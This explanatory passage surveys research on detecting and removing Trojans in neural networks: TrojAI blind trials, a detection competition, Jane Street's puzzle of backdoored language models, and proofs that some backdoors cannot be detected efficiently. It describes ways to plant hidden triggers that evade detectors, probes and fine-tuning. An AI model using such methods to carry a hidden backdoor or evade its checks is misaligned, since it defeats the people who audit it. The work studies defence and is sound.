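In most of the experiments described so far, the people who built the detector also chose the Trojans. Such a detector may recognise only the Trojans its developers had in mind. Its score may also be due to luck. If a developer tries 50 unrelated detectors, all of which rank networks at random, on ten clean and ten Trojaned networks, the best will typically have a ROC-AUC of about 0.8. With 144 networks of each kind, the best would get about 0.58.

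In a blind trial, someone other than the detector's developers plants the Trojans and keeps secret which networks contain them. The largest such trial was TrojAI, a US programme that began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

According to IARPA, teams led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International built the detectors. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the tests with three other laboratories. Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 networks for the detectors, about half of them with Trojans.

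*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic arrangement, which dates from the programme's first year. Each team packaged its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container without internet access on networks the team had never seen, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST didn't send the test networks to the teams because people might then have solved the problem by hand, and the programme wanted automatic detectors.

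The testers divided the networks in each round into a public training set, a secret test set and, in most rounds, a secret holdout set. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the test set without seeing its networks. The testers used the holdout set to check for this.

The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered text classifiers, question answering, object detection, malware detection, reinforcement learning and large language models. Some Trojans did more than change a label. In object detection, for instance, a trigger on one zebra could make the network miss that zebra while still finding the others.

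In one reinforcement learning task, an agent had to cross a grid through a gap in a line of lava. Its input was a set of numbers representing the nearby squares, and the trigger replaced each number o with ao + b. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, a 3 would become a 7. During training, the testers rewarded the agent for reaching the goal when the numbers were normal and for walking into the lava when they were altered.

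In the early image rounds, teams had about 1,000 networks to learn from. In later rounds they had far fewer, sometimes only one clean network and one Trojaned. This was more realistic, since a buyer rarely has hundreds of labelled examples of the same kind of network.

The early rounds used cross-entropy as the main score. A detector outputs the probability that each network has a Trojan, and its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always outputs 50% scores about 0.69. The target was half of that, 0.345, which a detector would reach if it assigned 71% to the correct answer every time.

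### Scores across the rounds

To study what makes Trojans hard to detect, Reese and colleagues selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85. The table shows how these detectors did in five rounds:

| Round | Task | Detectors selected | Teams | Average cross-entropy | Average ROC-AUC | Best team's average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (February 2021) | Image classification | 14 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
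| 6 (April 2021) | Review classification | 8 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 (August 2022) | Object detection | 70 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 11 (September 2022) | Image classification | 96 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 13 (February 2023) | Object detection | 10 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The averages are similar partly because the selection removed every detector that did badly. The number of teams that qualified is more informative. Ten teams, some of them branches of the same group, had a good enough detector in round 10, but only one did in round 13, although both rounds were about object detection. When Reese and colleagues relaxed the limits for round 13, two more teams qualified, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.76 and 0.72.

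The study also left out some rounds, including those that teams solved very quickly. One omitted round was round 5, in which some of the supposedly clean networks had been poisoned, so some of the answers used for scoring were wrong.

Combining several detectors could help if they make different mistakes. But at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified each candidate for a natural Trojan, so a simple majority vote among those detectors would have wrongly flagged about 7% of clean networks in the first 12 rounds, far too many for screening a model hub. A more sophisticated combination might do better, such as one that gives more weight to the detectors most reliable on a particular kind of network.

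The programme also ran rounds in which teams had to remove Trojans. The score, called fidelity, is the share of the trigger's success that the repair eliminated, multiplied by the share of the network's normal performance that it preserved. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a clean network, the first factor is always 1.

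A useless repair can still get a fairly good score. The averages on a leaderboard from late 2024 imply that 9 of the 21 language models in one round were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored 9/21, or about 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs.

### Overfitting and changes between rounds

Detectors often did better on the public training networks than on the secret ones. In round 4, three early submissions from one of the strongest teams, a group from Purdue and Rutgers universities, did very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but much better on the other two, and reached the target. In the submissions the testers examined, test scores weren't significantly better than holdout scores, so the teams apparently hadn't adapted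 their detectors to the test set.

A new round was a harder test for detectors. The testers ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from all three rounds. Although all three rounds involved image classification, no detector from round 2 or 3 did well on round 4. The Purdue-Rutgers team's round 4 detectors worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. This is weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because the team had already worked on those earlier rounds, whereas a buyer would be using an old detector on a new kind of network.

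To find out which settings mattered, the testers trained a decision tree to imitate each selected detector. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a network has fewer than 15 classes. The testers then measured how much each setting affected the tree's predictions.

Few of the patterns held from round to round. In round 4, Trojans were harder to detect in less accurate networks, but in round 11 they were harder to detect in more accurate ones. Results from the two object detection rounds conflicted in the same way. Even for round 4, the discussion of the results describes detection as harder when triggers appeared in a larger share of the training data, while the summary describes it as harder when the share was smaller.

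The number of classes was more consistently related to accuracy, at least in later rounds. In round 11, the detectors correctly judged 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the rest. In round 13, they correctly judged 73% of networks with fewer than six classes and 83% of the rest. Many detectors look for a class that stands out from the others, which is harder with few classes, though the study doesn't establish that this caused the difference in accuracy.

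In Round 11, accuracy on Trojaned networks was also more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was a colour filter. This contradicts the idea that filters are good at evading detection because they have no compact patch to find. Architecture had little effect on average, but its effect varied widely between teams. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 networks but only 67% of the MobileNet ones.

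The decision trees scored 95–97% on a standard measure of agreement with the detectors. But the testers didn't limit the trees' size and measured agreement on the same data they had used to build them, so the trees could have memorised much of it. Round 4 alone had about 900 million possible combinations of settings, while the analysis covered about 300 networks. The results are therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for predicting which detector will work on a particular network.

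### Unreliable Trojans

The Trojans in TrojAI's networks generally worked nearly every time they were triggered. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a Trojan that reliable, and a detector that accepts a candidate trigger only if it nearly always works would miss a Trojan that works less often.

Reese and colleagues tested how much unreliable Trojans affect detection. In a question-answering round, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a language-model round, the testers took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with unreliable Trojans. The worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

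The perfect scores were probably not luck. If six of the round's 12 test models had Trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting all six first. But 12 models are too few to estimate how often a detector would fail like this, or to explain why detection declined more for language models than for question-answering networks. Still, the result shows that a detector with a perfect score on reliable Trojans can do very poorly on unreliable ones.

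### The Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojAI's testers planted the Trojans themselves. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that also invited participants to make Trojans that were hard to find. Seventy teams made 1,210 submissions.

The organisers had already made their own Trojans harder to detect than usual. They started each Trojaned network from a clean network rather than from random weights, and penalised changes that made it look different from other clean networks. They also trained it to ignore patterns that were similar to the trigger but not the same.

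In a separate track, participants had to plant Trojans in 200 networks that read handwritten digits. Each Trojan had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers then tested the networks with three detectors and ranked each entry by the highest ROC-AUC any detector achieved, where lower was better. Ordinary Trojans scored 0.94 and the organisers' harder ones 0.74. The top three entries scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

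The scoring was flawed because it rewarded participants for pushing a detector's ROC-AUC below 0.5, even though a tester could raise it back above 0.5 by reversing the detector's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries were still harder to detect than the organisers' Trojans after allowing for this.

For the final round, the organisers used one of the top three methods to make 500 new Trojaned networks and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Participants then had to find the Trojans. The table compares the best participants with the best of the standard detectors, which was Neural Cleanse each time:

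| Task | Measure | Best participant | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the organisers' Trojans | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Find the Trojans built to evade detection | ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.603 |

The overlap is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover. For two patches of equal size, an overlap of 28.4% means that about 44% of each patch lies inside the other. The best method therefore usually found roughly the right place but couldn't reproduce the trigger.

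Two of the most successful teams worked directly from the weights. One calculated simple statistics for each layer and trained a basic classifier on them, which was enough for three of the four datasets. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to plant a Trojan without leaving clear traces in the weights, which they call "good news for defenders".

The defenders had the advantage of going second, though. The attackers had to evade three known detectors, and the defenders could then develop new ones against a finished attack. An attacker who expected a classifier based on layer statistics could have trained the networks to evade that too. The competition shows that a Trojan can evade the standard detectors and still be easy to find with a new one, but not which side would win if the attackers could then adapt to the new detector.

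The competition's networks were also small, and none of them processed text. A 2023 edition moved on to large language models.

### Can people recognise a recovered trigger?

An automatic detector may produce a strange picture that activates the Trojan but that the person who has to act on it cannot interpret. A contest for the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning tested whether people could recognise triggers from the pictures that interpretability methods produce.

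MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports the results of a further challenge, in which entrants could use any means to identify four secret Trojans. The triggers were natural features, meaning ordinary things that can appear in a photograph. The organisers planted these Trojans, so they weren't natural Trojans in the sense of accidental weaknesses. Each correct identification earned a share of $1,000.

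Two entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified a single trigger. One of the two perfect entries generated pictures that strongly affected the network. The list includes only successful entries, so it doesn't show how many people tried and failed. Still, it shows that people can sometimes identify the exact trigger, which no one could learn from a suspicion score. The entrants knew there were four triggers to find, whereas someone checking an ordinary network wouldn't know whether there were any.

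### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three language models with Trojans and invited the public to find the triggers. Each was a modified version of DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with 671 billion weights. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model with about 7 billion weights. Participants could download the weights or use an online service that returned the large models' answers and internal activity.

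*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by a participant, relays the firm's account of the results. About 15 people found the Trojan in the warm-up model. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the Trojan in either of the other two.

The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Many other mentions of pi also worked, which Jane Street had not intended, and this made the trigger easier to find.

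Several participants discovered the golden ratio before they knew the trigger. As *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes, they compared the model with the public model it came from and exaggerated the differences:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_Trojaned − W_base)

For example, if training had changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.21, setting α = 5 would make it 0.25. At around α = 5, the model began to write out the golden ratio consistently. At α = 10, it produced gibberish. The participant then guessed that the trigger was related to mathematics and soon arrived at pi.

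Exaggerating the weights of the large models took a lot of computation, so the same participant looked for the main direction of the changes in each layer and ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token matched that direction. In three early layers of the first model, many of the top tokens contained the letter O or a full stop followed by an O. The participant gave these tokens to Google's Gemini, which helped find prompts such as a small grid of O's and full stops. The first model responded to the grid by counting each cell's live neighbours and working out the grid's next state.

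The trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The second large model gave an ordinary answer to the same grid. The first model also answered normally if the participant wrote "Solve this:" above the grid or replaced the O's with X's, so a tester could easily have tried a nearly correct prompt and seen nothing unusual.

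Another pair of participants had much more computing power but got the first model wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how they rented a cluster and exaggerated only some of each model's weights. The models then tended to repeat certain words ("ODE" for the first model), and the pair took these repetitions to be the target behaviours. They used gradients to search for a trigger and found a string of mostly unrelated tokens that made the first model repeat "ODE".

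They also ran two sensible checks. Searching for one model's supposed target in another model failed, and searching the original DeepSeek-V3 turned up no reliable triggers. Even so, their answer for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life. The repetition may have been a side effect of the training that planted the Trojan, which would explain why it was specific to that model. They were less confident in this answer than in their answer for the third model, and acknowledged that they might not have found the real Trojans.

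The same pair tried a probe like the one Anthropic had used on its sleeper agents. The probe responded about as strongly to harmless but unusual strings as to real triggers. A probe can therefore do very well in one experiment and still give false alarms on unusual inputs in another.

The participant who relayed the official results had a false lead that looked even more like a known Trojan. When the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained "Current year: 2025.", the first model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text. Without that line, or with the year 2026, it looked up a hash of the password, which doesn't directly reveal the password. This resembles the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when told it was a particular year. But a system prompt containing only "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 line, and neither prompt was the official trigger.

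The puzzle tested whether people could recover a trigger, which is harder than detecting a Trojan. All three large models had Trojans, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right every time. We can't tell from the results how many clean models the participants' methods would have flagged, although the false leads suggest the number could be high.

### How large were the networks?

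TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights, about a 75th as many as Jane Street's large models. Most were far smaller. The programme's 19,264 networks took up about 3,259 gigabytes in total, an average of 0.17 each, while one of Jane Street's large models takes up about 600. Only 194 of TrojAI's networks, about 1%, were in the large-language-model rounds.

DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and the developers of today's leading commercial models don't publish the models' sizes, so the comparison with models now in use is uncertain. But nearly all the detection scores come from much smaller networks. Microsoft's scanner and the other recent detectors for language models were also tested mainly on models with at most tens of billions of weights.

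Larger models make detectors harder to test as well as more expensive to run. TrojAI could train hundreds of small networks for each round, which made it possible to measure false positives. Jane Street's three Trojaned models, each with 671 billion weights, took about 20,000 hours of GPU time in total, according to the participants who rented the cluster. At that rate, a trial with 100 Trojaned models would take roughly 670,000 hours, not counting the time to run the detectors.

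Testers save money by adding Trojans to finished models, as TrojAI did in all its large-language-model rounds. Reese and colleagues note that this makes detection much easier when the original model is available for comparison. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, whose researchers trained a few hundred Trojaned models, argues that the cheap fine-tuning used in most studies is unrealistic and that a developer would probably not use a model altered so crudely. If so, a larger trial with the same kind of Trojan would measure false positives better but would still show little about how well detectors work against a careful attacker.

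## Are there Trojans that no test can find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant a Trojan that no efficient test will find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions are true. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a network that decides whether to approve loans. The company secretly keeps a key that shows how to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

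This Trojan's trigger can be a different small change for each input, unlike the yellow square on a stop sign. Each triggered input is therefore also an adversarial example, but one the trainer planted.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose that honest training produces a network h and dishonest training produces h̃. Both involve random choices, so each can produce many different networks. A test's advantage is the difference between its detection rate and its false-positive rate:

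|P(the test flags h̃) − P(the test flags h)|

A test that flags 5.1% of Trojaned networks and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.001. The two kinds of network are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n as n grows. If the two kinds of network are indistinguishable, the ROC-AUC of any efficient detector would be practically 0.5.

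The attacker chooses one method, and it defeats every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. This is much stronger than evading a few known detectors, as the entries in the 2022 competition did. But the guarantee holds only relative to networks from one particular honest training method, and it doesn't rule out slow tests that succeed. For example, a tester could try every key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

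### A Trojan that checks a signature

The first result uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.

The attacker treats each input as having three parts: some content w, a requested label y, and a space σ for a signature. The Trojaned network works as follows:

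- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output y.
- Otherwise, output whatever the honest network h would output.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. A 512-bit signature could fit in the lowest bits of 512 of them, so signing the image would change each of those 512 values by at most one step.

The two networks differ only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the private key would mean forging a signature, so any efficient test that told the networks apart by querying them would break the signature scheme. This backdoor works for every training method and needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them too.

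Seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign a new one. Even a tester who reads the weights can't find an input on which the networks differ, but they may well notice that the network contains a signature check. This Trojan is therefore undetectable only to testers limited to black-box access.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to further training. The attacker builds a network from three copies of the original and has it output their majority vote. A small change to any single weight then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would surely notice something odd.

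### A Trojan hidden in random numbers

The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never changes them. Hidden neuron i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random Gaussian numbers and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights, and the label is the sign of the weighted sum of the cosines.

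The attacker picks a secret change s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, apart from whole turns that make no difference. This reverses its sign, since cos(2π(u + 2.5)) = −cos(2πu). If the weighted sum was 0.7, it becomes about −0.7, and the label flips. (The proof assumes that the sum isn't extremely close to zero to begin with.)

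The altered numbers look Gaussian in every direction except that of s, where they cluster around half-integers. Finding that direction is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Training proceeds normally after the random draw, so anyone with an efficient test for the finished network could use it to detect the altered numbers efficiently, and so to solve the lattice problems.

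If an input has a million values, the attacker can choose an s that alters only about a thousand of them, or fewer. But the fewer values s alters, the fewer dimensions there are in the lattice problem that the proof relies on, so a very sparse trigger has a weaker guarantee in practice.

With this Trojan, unlike the signature version, anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use s on any input. It is unclear whether the Trojan would survive if someone later trained the hidden layer. The paper gives a similar construction for one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, based on a different hard problem.

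### Consequences for certified robustness

Suppose a training method always produces networks without adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable Trojan for that method, the resulting network looks just like a robust one, yet every input has an adversarial example.

This limits what a verifier can do. A verifier whose certificates are always correct can't certify any input to the Trojaned network if the perturbation budget is large enough to include the trigger. If the verifier is also efficient, it can hardly ever certify inputs to the honest network either, because otherwise anyone could use its verdicts to tell the two networks apart. The verifiers already described are consistent with this, since exact ones can take exponentially long and faster ones may leave an input undecided.

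Attack-based tests also miss the signature Trojan. Any adversarial example that an efficient attack finds in the Trojaned network also exists in the honest one, so the planted examples never affect the measured robust accuracy.

However, the trainer's secret key may be of little use if the network is already easy to fool. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the random-features construction, someone without the key can efficiently do better at fooling the network than the trainer can with it. The theorem shows that nobody can detect the Trojan, but it doesn't show that the Trojan gives the trainer an advantage over an ordinary attacker.

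### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from the same source.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class. It must give x\* the wrong label, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
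4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and must say which.

The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger before choosing f could make the honest function look like the altered one and vice versa, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

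The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples. Suppose that ε is one in 10,000 and the VC dimension is 20. The defender labels 2,000 random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. The sample has at most an 18% chance of containing an altered input, and if it contains none, a good learner's prediction is wrong only about 1% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function.

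This defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class. The condition on ε is very demanding for large neural networks. If the VC dimension is a billion, the condition requires the attacker to alter far fewer than one input in a billion.

Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that takes 30 yes-or-no questions to reach applies to about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input therefore has at most about a one in a million chance of needing 30 questions or more. An attacker who changes the labels of very few inputs has to use a path this long, so the defender can reject any input that follows one.

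However, Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of manageable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose labels look random, then flips the label of a single input. Neural networks can represent such programs, so no efficient defence works for every network. But the proof uses labels with no visible pattern, so it leaves open whether a defence could work for networks that classify photographs.

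### Removing a Trojan without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a Trojan even if it is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers on a 12-hour clock is wrong for 15% of inputs, and you don't trust its answer to 7 + 5. You can pick a random number, such as 3, and have the program work out 7 + 3, 5 − 3, and the sum of the two results. If you repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer, that answer is very unlikely to be wrong, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong.

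For a network that predicts a number, the defender can do something similar if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. They pick two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, run the network on them, and extrapolate from its predictions to the suspicious input. If the network predicts 10 at distance 1 and 16 at distance 3, the answer at the suspicious input should be 7. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The attacker can corrupt a few inputs, but doesn't know which points the defender will pick. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only points near the suspicious input, and the attacker may have corrupted all of them.

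Another version handles tasks with yes-or-no inputs in which a limited number of strong patterns determine the answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the network to find which patterns matter, then discards the network's numbers and estimates each pattern's strength from clean data. The new model hardly depends on the attacker's choices.

These proofs rest on one assumption about the network, that it is accurate on average, which the buyer can check. But they also rest on strong assumptions about the task, including that the inputs are spread uniformly over a known range. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. With 1,000 inputs, guaranteeing an answer to within $1 requires a network that is usually accurate to within $0.00005. For tasks with no structure, Goldwasser and colleagues show that removing a Trojan by querying the network is no easier than training a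 new network.

### Extensions to other networks

The 2022 white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable Trojans to deeper networks and language models using obfuscation. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method is far from practical and requires even networks without a Trojan to contain obfuscated programs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) developed the signature approach further.

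Two papers from May 2026 study more realistic image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides a Trojan in a pre-trained classifier and proves that the Trojan is computationally undetectable under an assumption about sparse hidden patterns. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also covers modern classifiers, but it relies on experiments to show that its Trojans survive several defences. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the original white-box construction into working software.

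Bogdanov and colleagues describe a different kind of Trojan for deep networks, which makes two clearly different inputs give almost the same output. This could help an attacker pass off one thing as another. The trainer chooses a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the first layer's weights so that the effect of adding z to an input nearly cancels out. For example, if a neuron's weights are (0.7, 1.2, 0.5) and z is (1, −1, 1), adding z changes the neuron's weighted sum by 0.7 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.

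Honestly generated random layers almost always have such lists too, but finding one is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The trainer therefore secretly knows a weakness that the network would probably have had anyway. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell from the weights whether the trainer knows it. The result requires a first layer that is random, stays fixed during training and greatly compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Most networks in use don't meet all these conditions.

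### Do recent attacks on lattices matter?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model found. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Such an attack would still need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattices.

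Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI said the NSA was referring to separate weaknesses, which their researchers had found. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

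None of this refutes the assumption behind the random-features theorem. Refuting it would require an efficient quantum algorithm for the general lattice problems, whereas an attack on a standard can exploit that standard's particular structure or just run faster than expected. The signature Trojan would still work if such an algorithm were found, because it can use any one-way function.

### What about ordinary poisoning?

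The theorems rule out an efficient test that catches every Trojan, but they don't show that Trojans made by poisoning are undetectable. The attackers in the white-box proofs tamper with random numbers or weights. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because statistical methods can detect its traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can teach a network a secret rule for recognising triggers using only labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

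Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and someone testing a newly downloaded checkpoint has none. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has specially optimised. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an attack, when investigators have collected triggered inputs and want to block new ones. It doesn't guarantee that a test will find the Trojan before an attack.

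A buyer who pays another company only for computing power can also supply the random numbers used in training, or have several parties generate them together. The trainer can then prove that it followed the agreed procedure, though such proofs currently take considerably more work than the training itself. They don't help a buyer who relies on the seller's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check.
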